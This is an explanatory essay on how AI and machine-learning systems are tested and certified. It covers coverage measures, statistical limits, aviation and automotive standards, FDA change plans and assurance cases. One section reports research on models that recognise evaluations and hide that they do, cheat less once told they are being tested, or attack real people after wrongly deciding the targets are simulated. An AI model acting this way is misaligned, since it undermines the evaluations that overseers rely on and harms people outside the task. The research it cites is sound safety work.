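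Nobody has a behavioural model of the human body that could predict who will fall ill, but a vaccine trial still provides good evidence because researchers know the population and can include enough people of each age and state of health. For an image classifier tested on street scenes, nobody has a list of the groups that a sample should include. In these cases, the missing sampling method matters more than the missing behavioural model.

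This also suggests that testing can establish more about ChatGPT than Sifakis allows. He argues that testers lack criteria for covering natural language and judging what is significant in it. But a company that runs a chatbot can randomly sample real conversations with its users. If graders agree closely on whether an answer breaks a written norm, the result is statistical evidence of how well the chatbot follows that norm, at least until the users or the AI model change.

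### Coverage of code and of neural networks

Developers of conventional software use coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. Suppose the braking car's controller contains this rule:

brake if pedestrian and (close or fast)

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every line, so one test in which the car brakes is enough to cover the braking command. Branch coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false, which takes a second test in which the car does not brake. Neither would necessarily reveal that a programmer had left "or fast" out of the braking condition.

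Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which changing that condition changes the decision while the others stay the same. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough here:

| Test | Pedestrian | Close | Fast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | no | no | no |
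| D | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests A and B show that "pedestrian" matters, A and C show that "close" matters, and C and D show that "fast" matters. If the programmer had left out "or fast", the car would not brake in test D. For n conditions, n + 1 tests are often enough, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires MC/DC at its highest level.

Coverage is informative in conventional software because a programmer wrote each line and condition for a reason, so a line that no test executes reflects an unchecked decision. A typical image network, by contrast, performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testing it with one photograph can achieve 100% statement coverage and reveal almost nothing about the network.

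Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of the network itself the tests cover. In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues published DeepXplore, a testing tool that introduced neuron coverage, the proportion of a network's units that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Later measures divided each unit's range of outputs into sections and counted how many the tests reached. Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), requiring tests that show how a change in one layer affects a unit in the next.

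High coverage on such measures can still leave most of the behaviour untested. A few dozen inputs might switch each of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network both on and off, but the network's output depends on which combination of them is on.

DeepXplore found thousands of errors. It took several networks trained for the same task and searched for inputs on which they disagreed, while also trying to increase coverage by activating new units. Disagreement served as the oracle, because if one network steers left and another steers right in the same scene, at least one is probably wrong. Since the search pursued disagreement and coverage together, it was unclear how much coverage contributed. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that such results owed more to the search for adversarial inputs than to high coverage. Harel-Canada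 and colleagues reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that the tests they generated with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects and looked less natural.

Searching for disagreements is worth doing, but an assessor should give little weight to a neuron coverage of 95%. Unlike a condition in code, a neuron isn't written by someone to meet a requirement, so nobody knows what remains unchecked when the tests leave one uncovered.

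### Getting by with less data

Testing alone cannot verify most targets in practice, so engineers have looked for other evidence that can replace some of the test kilometres. Near misses are an obvious candidate because they are much more common than collisions. Engineers can extrapolate from near misses to collisions using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods.

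Suppose that in 400,000 km of testing, the car's safety margin when braking for a pedestrian falls below 1.5 metres 100 times, below 1 metre 10 times and below half a metre once. Each half-metre reduction in the margin makes the event ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the margin falls to zero 0.1 times in 400,000 km, which is one collision in 4 million km. The test covered a small fraction of the 11.5 million km that the rule of three requires.

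The estimate is not very precise. Even if the pattern holds exactly, 100 near misses would be compatible with anything from about one collision in a million km to one in 15 million. The pattern also may not hold, because extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, such as when the car brakes slightly too late. If the network fails to detect the person in the dark coat, the car does not brake at all. This kind of collision can happen without any earlier near misses, so neither the data nor the forecast would include it.

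Engineers can also use what they know from examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to do this called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect another 10n hours without a failure. Without that prior confidence, the chance of another 10n hours without a failure would be only about one in 11.

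The arithmetic shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the system does have a fault, and let x be the chance that a system with this fault survives the n hours of testing. The probability of a failure in the next 10n hours is then

0.05x(1 − x¹⁰) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

To be conservative, engineers assume the worst value of x. A fault that often causes failures would have shown up in the test, and one that very rarely causes them will probably not show up later. The worst case lies in between, at x ≈ 0.79, and gives a probability of 3.6%, so the engineers can be 96.4% confident. But they were already 95% confident that the system would never fail, so the test added very little. If they had started with 50% confidence, the same test would have raised it to only about 60%.

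Airlines can apply this method in stages, a process Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type may fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that much flying. The first year's experience then supports the next year, when more aircraft are flying. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone, but accepts it where engineers had justified confidence beforehand. For aircraft software, that confidence comes from the traceable requirements and reviews. A learned component has no equivalent source of confidence, and each update may invalidate the experience gained so far.

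A third possibility is to change the design so that each part needs less testing. BMW has made an argument of this kind for cars that perceive the road through three separate channels, for example a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car acts on what at least two of them report. If each channel is wrong in a proportion p of situations, and their errors are independent, then at least two are wrong in about

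3p²

If the target is one error in a million situations, testing the complete system would take about 3 million situations without an error. With voting, each of the three channels may be wrong once in 1,732 situations, which takes about 5,200 situations to show, and the same drives can test all three channels. This reduces the testing by a factor of almost 600. BMW's argument gives a factor of 100 or more.

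All of this assumes that the channels make errors independently of one another, which is a separate question from whether one network's errors persist from frame to frame. If 1% of the situations that fool one channel also fool another, joint errors occur about six times in a million, well above the target. To rule that out by testing, developers would have to run all three channels together through about 3 million situations, which is the effort that voting was supposed to save. They can instead argue from physics that different sensors fail in different situations. The colour of a coat doesn't affect a radar, for example, though heavy fog affects both a camera and a lidar. This argument relies on a model of the sensors, which is easier to obtain than a model of the network.

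### AI models that recognise tests

Every method described so far relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. A bridge responds to a lorry's weight in the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but software can detect a test and change its behaviour. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only when they detected a laboratory test. Language models can also recognise tests, even though nobody programmed them to.

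According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AI models do not always mention such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports earlier AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

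Testing relies on the assumption that the test runs are a representative sample of the runs in use, which may not hold. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of the tests, 300 test tasks would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, in line with the rule of three. If it recognises 96% of them, the rate of misbehaviour in testing falls to 0.04%, and the chance of seeing none in 300 tasks rises to 89%. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.04% rate in testing, but not of the 1% rate in use.

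An AI model that recognises tests still gives a representative sample of its behaviour if it suspects a test equally often in real use, or if it behaves the same way regardless. Assessors therefore need to know how much suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic on this point. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier AI models. The published figures do little to show whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

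Some experiments have found that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line at the start of the task saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

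Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real work. All six AI models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring improved its behaviour if the description was correct and worsened it if the description was wrong. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour. A test score can therefore be too low as well as too high, and an assessor cannot correct it without knowing which.

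An AI model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's evaluations of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The AI model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the AI model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failure therefore counts against a system even if it recognised the test, although passing a test it recognised is weaker evidence in its favour.

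Developers can get a representative sample by checking what their AI models do in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track the gap directly. It is harder to supply an oracle for real use, because nobody designed the situations or knows the right answers in advance. The data also arrive only after release, too late for an assessor deciding whether to allow it.

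## How safety standards are changing the assessment process

Regulators approving conventional aircraft software can rely on DO-178C's links between requirements and code. Training a neural network produces no such links, so standards bodies have had to decide what else developers should document. According to Zietsman, the planned aviation standard replaces complete requirements with a complete description of the operating conditions. Developers will trace the history of the data and the network instead of the code, and show statistical limits on performance instead of deterministic behaviour.

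### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. The idea comes from a joint study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, which produced the first proposed guidelines for the safety of machine learning in aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. The study appeared in 2020 as *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). A second CoDANN report, from 2021, covered running a trained network on aircraft hardware and is the source of the remark that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical.

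EASA turned these ideas into detailed guidance in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They also have to show that the network meets its requirements, works on new data and withstands disturbances.

Aviation engineers usually picture development as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests at each level. EASA's process is shaped like a W. Developers go from requirements through data to a trained network and verify it, then implement it in software or hardware for the aircraft and verify the result.

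TaxiNet is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Developers of a network like this start with the requirements that the aircraft's design places on it, including the ability to detect images unlike those it was built for. They then define the network's ODD as a set of parameters with ranges. These describe the surroundings, such as light and weather, and the sensor, such as contrast or blur from vibration. Experts review the list, because a condition missing from it will probably be missing from the data too. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a more systematic way to define an ODD. Its method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts for a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks.

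### Data requirements and control of training

Developers next write requirements for the data, covering where each image came from, how accurate its label is, and whether the collection is complete and representative of the ODD. They divide the images into three sets, one to train the network, one to compare versions during development, and one for the final test. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any images with the other two, and EASA prefers it to consist mainly of real images.

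Developers may also need a new test set if the final test reveals a weakness and they retrain the network to correct it. They have now used the old set to choose the network, so a good score on it may only show that they fitted the network to those images.

For the training, developers record the network's design, learning algorithm, loss function and random starting point. They set acceptable levels of performance and robustness in advance and provide evidence that the training is reproducible. They also examine how much the result changes if they replace some images, add labelling errors or start from different random numbers. EASA does not accept networks that continue to learn in operation.

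Training produces some requirements that nobody can trace back to the aircraft, such as a minimum image contrast. Developers have to pass these to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. This step is the nearest equivalent to DO-178C's rule on extraneous code, but it only catches requirements that someone has written down, so it would miss a network that had learned to follow oil stains instead of the painted line.

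Older concepts can be awkward to apply to networks. Under EASA's guidance on purchased networks, for example, developers should identify the functions they do not use and prepare to deactivate them. They can remove a routine from a conventional program, but the same weights in a network usually serve several functions, so it is unclear what they would remove.

### Evidence of generalisation

EASA asks developers for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error in operation:

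G = |E_out − E_in|

The limit takes the form of a probability statement. With a probability of more than 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than ε. One classic result from statistical learning theory gives

G < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures the variety of patterns the network's design could fit. For large networks, d is typically at least as high as the number of weights. Suppose d is one million, the developers have one million images, and δ is 5%. The formula then limits the gap to 0.83, so a network with no errors in training might still be wrong 83% of the time in operation. To lower the limit to one percentage point, the developers would need about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks.

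For the time being, it suggests limits that developers can calculate from the test set and that do not depend on the network's complexity. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n independent test images by less than

√[ln 20 / (2n)]

About 15,000 images are enough for a limit of one percentage point, however many weights the network has. Like other statistical testing, the calculation assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images the camera will capture in operation. One percentage point is also a very wide margin for a critical system.

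EASA has managed work on better methods with funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project that looked for concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives.

### Verifying the deployed network

Developers then test the trained network against its requirements throughout the ODD. The tests include unusual conditions, inputs outside the ODD and deliberately misleading images. EASA considers formal methods promising for this purpose, but in 2024 it considered them limited to small regions around particular inputs.

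The tests also have to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten conditions with five values each give almost ten million complete combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. Each test image covers 45 of those pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. However, the network may fail only when three conditions coincide, such as a wet surface, low sun and worn paint, and tests that cover every pair can easily miss that combination.

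Developers often change a trained network to fit it into an aircraft's computer. They may convert it to another format, remove weights or store numbers less precisely. They have to identify each change and show that it has not harmed the properties they verified. They then rerun the test set on the converted network, and test the network on the aircraft's hardware with the real sensors connected. Finally, they check that the verification was complete, including whether the test set covered the whole ODD.

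If developers cannot explain the network well enough to meet all the objectives, EASA expects additional measures, such as the guards discussed earlier, to deal with the remaining risk.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA initially accepts learned components only for less critical functions. For supervised learning, which uses labelled training data, it excludes assurance levels A and B, the two highest. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it accepts only level D, the lowest level with assurance requirements. Engineers may not assign a lower level to a part inside the learned component on the grounds that the rest of the system limits the danger.

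The agency is turning the guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and, according to EASA, is also a response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

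Two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing a joint standard called ED-324 or ARP6983. It is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for conventional software, giving American and European regulators one accepted method. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication and reported that the first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in June 2027.

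According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning and networks that stay fixed after training. It leaves out information security and human factors, and for aircraft it goes no higher than level C. For air traffic management, the draft went one level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance allowed, so publication alone would not settle what the agency accepts.

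Manufacturers can agree a method of compliance with a regulator without waiting for the standard. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how Collins Aerospace did this with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network needed only level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. It was a sensible first case, but the agreement shows little about networks whose mistakes a pilot would have no time to correct.

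### Harm without a fault

Carmakers already had a standard, ISO 26262, which covers harm caused by electronic malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. But the braking car can fail to detect the person in the dark coat even when its camera is working and its software is carrying out every calculation as designed, so engineers may have no malfunction to repair.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and attributes the harm to a functional insufficiency that a triggering condition brings out. In the car, the insufficiency is the network's poor detection of people who contrast little with their background, and the triggering condition is a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. The specification may also be insufficient. If it doesn't require the car to detect people lying on the road, the car could meet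 all its requirements and still run over someone lying there.

This separates the network's weakness from the condition that triggers it, which an accident investigator might otherwise treat as a single problem. The coat is a triggering condition, not a defect, and the network may have the same weakness for years before a similar coat appears, if one ever does. Engineers can therefore reduce the danger by improving the network or by keeping the car away from that condition, for example by limiting its speed at dusk.

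The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the system's design or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers cannot count the unknown scenarios, but a statistical method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of how often such scenarios will occur. Suppose test drivers record 200 late detections and sort them by triggering condition, and 12 of the conditions appear only once. The method estimates that 12 in 200, or 6%, of future late detections will have a triggering condition not yet on the list. This assumes that future driving resembles the test driving and that the network stays the same. The method does not identify the missing conditions.

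### One missed pedestrian in the ISO/PAS 8800 cycle

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a cycle in which developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, collect data, train and evaluate the network, and argue that the result is safe enough. When an evaluation or experience on the road reveals a shortcoming, they return to an earlier step. Approval therefore depends on evidence that developers must keep up to date.

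Suppose a car brakes late for a person in a dark coat, and the manufacturer receives the recording. Its engineers find that the camera was clean and the controller responded in time, but the network missed the person in every frame until the car was 12 metres away. They then search the training data and find that only 40 of 100,000 pictures show people in dark clothing at dusk.

The engineers then go back to the requirements. The requirement to detect pedestrians at 20 metres or more already covered this person, but the test had measured only an average over all pedestrians. The engineers add a separate requirement for low-contrast pedestrians and a data requirement for 5,000 pictures of them. They reserve some of these pictures for testing. Until a new network is ready, they can make the existing cars drive more slowly at dusk.

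After retraining the network, developers have to repeat the old tests as well as the new one. Suppose 1% of pedestrians have low contrast.

| Pedestrians | Missed by the old network | Missed by the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 30% | 4% |
| All others | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Average | 1.29% | 1.23% |

The new network is far better at detecting people in dark coats, but its average performance has hardly changed because it has become slightly worse at detecting everyone else. If the developers had tested only people in dark coats, they would have reported the improvement and missed the loss. They now have to decide whether to accept the loss, adjust the data and train again, or add a radar. If they release the new network, they update the safety argument, remove the speed limit if the evidence supports it, and monitor for further late detections.

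ISO/PAS 8800 requires the manufacturer to document the reasons for the decision, but it does not give a figure that settles it. Those reasons are only as good as the division into groups. For example, if nobody lists wheelchair users separately, their detection rate could fall sharply without showing in the table.

### Change plans for medical devices

A full assessment for every update is slow, and a faulty network stays in use in the meantime. A 2022 change in US law allows a medical device manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

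The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a network that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, the plan might allow retraining with images from new types of scanner, provided that each new version still finds at least 92% of cases and correctly clears at least 85% of healthy patients. A version that looks for lung cancer would need a new application because it has a different purpose.

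Zietsman thinks these plans are the closest any regulator has come to stating when an AI approval should expire. They move the difficult judgement to the start, because the FDA has to decide whether a test is good enough before anyone has built the networks it will be used to assess.

Repeated testing is a particular danger. Suppose a version that falls just short of the target has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a manufacturer trains 20 such versions and tests each of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is

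1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A plan should therefore either limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data and a stricter target as attempts add up. For the braking car, the plan could cover new pictures of pedestrians, but the manufacturer would have to anticipate the kind of change. It would not have planned for dark coats before knowing that the network missed pedestrians wearing them.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

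The EU's AI Act places its strictest technical requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. Providers do this themselves for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, but an outside body must assess some biometric systems unless the provider has applied harmonised standards.

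Harmonised standards translate the Act's general wording into technical detail. If a provider follows one, authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary (a "presumption of conformity"). The standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them must justify its own methods.

The Act requires providers to test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are set in advance and suit its purpose. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The Act does not give a figure for accuracy, and no single figure could suit both a recruitment program and a system that controls a water supply. The standards therefore have to explain how to choose metrics and thresholds, test robustness and check the data.

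The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

The delay has affected the law too. The Act's original timetable applied the high-risk requirements from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed waiting for the standards, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) still gave August 2026, in July of that year, as the start date for providers' duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents.

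Cars and aircraft do not go through this conformity assessment. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, which is why EASA refers to the Act in NPA 2025-07. The Act's requirements on data and testing would apply to the manufacturer of the braking car only once they appear in vehicle regulations.

Like the FDA's plans, the Act allows for some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the initial assessment covered it.

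### Evidence about the process and about the product

Under these standards, much of the evidence developers provide describes how they worked. Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that such evidence does not show how a system affects people, and they want independent certification based on outcomes. They compare an AI system to a car. Buyers need to know more than that the maker followed good practice, so they rely on tests of the finished car and reports of what happens on the road.

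The FAA has made a narrower version of this objection against ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft concentrates on development processes instead of evaluating the deployed network. It has described six characteristics for which developers should set requirements and provide evidence:

- how closely the output agrees with the expected output
- how the network behaves inside and outside its ODD
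- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The objection is strong because the same process can produce different products. A manufacturer could train two pedestrian detectors on the same pictures, with the same documented procedure but different random starting points, and only one might detect people in dark coats. The training records would be equally good for both, so only testing the finished networks could reveal the difference. DO-178C also prescribes a process, but it produces short pieces of code that a reviewer can compare with their requirements, whereas a reviewer cannot read the network that learning assurance produces.

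Supporters of the new standards can argue that requirements on data and the ODD are evidence about the product. A learned component gets its behaviour from data, and EASA (2026) argues that the two are inseparable. The ODD also determines what a test result means. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians on sunny afternoons is a different product from one that finds 99% in all weathers. Even the FAA's list of product characteristics includes the completeness of the data. SAE International and EUROCAE say that their draft takes a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on meeting thresholds.

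This reply is convincing for test data and much less so for training data. A representative test set makes the finished network's measured error rate informative, while a representative training set only makes a good network more likely, and the two detectors above were trained on the same set. Records of the process still matter even when test results are good, because the results alone cannot show whether test pictures ended up in the training set or whether the developers tried 20 versions and reported the best.

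An assessor could therefore sort the evidence by whether it would look different if this particular network were dangerous. The test on the aircraft's own hardware and the measured effect of small disturbances would look different, while the choice of loss function and the records of where the pictures came from would not. EASA asks for both kinds of evidence, so it is an overstatement to say that it certifies only a process. But the product evidence it asks for is statistical and, for large networks, too weak for the most critical functions, so excluding levels A and B is reasonable.

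### Reassessment during operation

Evidence about a product also becomes outdated. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* makes any declaration of assurance depend on its being maintained, with new validation at fixed intervals or after particular events. Someone then has to decide which events require new validation and who has to prove what.

Aviation already has a rule of this kind for the software tools that engineers use in certification. Zietsman explains that under the standard DO-330, a regulator's earlier acceptance of a tool remains valid if nothing has changed. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, the applicant has to show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant has to qualify it again, and an analysis of the change determines how extensively. In doubtful cases, the old evidence no longer counts unless the applicant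 shows that it still holds.

The safety engineer Simon Burton proposes monitoring at the technical, operational and regulatory levels, any of which can trigger a reassessment. In the braking car, technical monitoring could count how often the radar reports an obstacle that the network has missed. Suppose the original assessment assumed two such cases per 100,000 km. If that rate is right, the manufacturer should see about four in 200,000 km, and the chance of seeing ten or more is less than 1%. If it sees ten, it should reassess the network without waiting for a collision.

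Operational monitoring tracks how people use the car. A delivery company might buy a fleet and drive it mainly in the evening, so that 10% of the pedestrians its cars encounter have low contrast, instead of 1%. The retrained network's average miss rate would then rise from 1.23% to 1.48%, even though its weights have not changed.

Regulators can compare accidents across manufacturers and revise what they expect of all of them. After a series of accidents involving runners, for example, they might raise the speed that developers must assume for pedestrians near the kerb. The braking car's manufacturer would then have to reassess the car, even if none of its own cars had hit anyone.

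## Assurance cases and independent review

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a carmaker has to argue that its pedestrian detector is safe enough. An assurance case makes that argument easier to judge by setting out in writing the developer's claims, the evidence for them, and how the evidence is supposed to support them. Under a third proposal for redefining assessment, reviewers would judge this reasoning and look for its weak points, instead of mainly checking that the developer followed a prescribed process.

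A safety case is an assurance case for safety. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Regulators set the goals and left operators to justify how they would meet them, because detailed rules can fall behind fast-changing technology.

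### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim being made.

For the braking car, the top claim might be that the car stops before it reaches any pedestrian in its path. The argument divides this into two smaller claims: the network reports every such pedestrian at 20 metres or more, and the car can stop within 20 metres. Test results support the first claim, and the stopping-distance calculation supports the second.

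The calculation in this case assumes a dry road, on which the car needs 18 metres. On a wet road it needs 25.5 metres, so the second claim is false for part of the car's ODD. A reviewer could miss this problem even after checking the tests and the calculation and finding no mistake in either.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes such assumptions easier to find. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the five kinds of step that the method allows in an argument: making an abstract claim more specific, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, splitting it into parts, supporting it with a calculation, and bringing in evidence. Developers can attach a side claim to a step to justify it. In the braking car, the calculation step would need a side claim that the calculation covers every road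 surface in the ODD. When that claim is written down, a reviewer is much more likely to consider whether it holds in rain.

### Searching for defeaters

Under Assurance 2.0, developers and assessors should also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. They record each one beside the step it threatens, and must then refute it with evidence, change the system or claim so that it no longer applies, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

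| Defeater in the braking car's case | Possible resolution |
|---|---|
| The road may be wet | Limit the car's speed in rain |
| The network may miss a person in a dark coat in every frame | Add a radar that can trigger the brakes |
| Some test images may have the wrong labels | Check a random sample of labels by hand |
| The test images may not resemble the roads where people drive | Compare them with recordings from those roads |

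The goal is indefeasible confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby's term for having no credible doubt left that could change the conclusion. This standard is demanding, and people can resolve only the defeaters they have thought of.

Counting the resolved defeaters does not measure how close a case is to that standard. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, describe an approach in which a claim with three of its five defeaters eliminated has a confidence of 3/5. They warn that this does not mean the claim has a 60% probability of being true. The two remaining defeaters might also differ greatly in importance, as a missing signature and the dark coat do. A developer could also raise the score by thinking up 95 trivial defeaters and eliminating them all.

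It matters which engineering steps reviewers examine. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. It traces the software-related accidents to requirements validation, in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

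The corporate and national AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 mostly left these steps out and relied on weak methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Even the proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI explicitly covered only three of the eight steps. The aircraft record is a good reason to question a case's hazards and scope before its test scores. Reviewers still can't neglect verification in AI systems, because aircraft software has a verification process that works and neural networks mostly don't.

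Templates, such as the two sets published by the University of York, can help reviewers notice what is missing. AMLAS covers a learned component trained for a particular purpose, including its safety requirements, training and test data, and performance. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the system around the component, including backups, monitoring and human oversight. In the braking car, AMLAS would prompt developers to justify the number of pictures of dark coats, and SACE would prompt them to explain what the car does when the network misses someone wearing one.

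AMLAS appeared in an engineering journal as Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi's *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (2025). Chen and colleagues object that developers must apply it largely by hand, and that it focuses on development and does not fully cover systems that keep learning in operation. A completed template can also look thorough even when its evidence is weak.

### A 99.5% pass rate that misses a 98% target

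Some defeaters weaken evidence without refuting it, and assessors need to know how strongly it still supports the claim. Suppose a detector must be right in at least 98% of cases and passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests (99.5%). But when people check 1,000 of the test labels, they find three wrong, and nobody is certain that the tests represent real use.

Herd and Burton use subjective logic to work out how far to trust a measured success rate, and the same method can be applied to this example. Subjective logic is a form of probability that keeps evidence against a claim separate from a lack of evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

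b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 is a convention that makes uncertainty 1 when there are no tests and lets it shrink as results come in. A single estimate is normally the belief plus half the uncertainty. For the 40,000 tests, the uncertainty is 0.00005 and the estimate is 99.5%.

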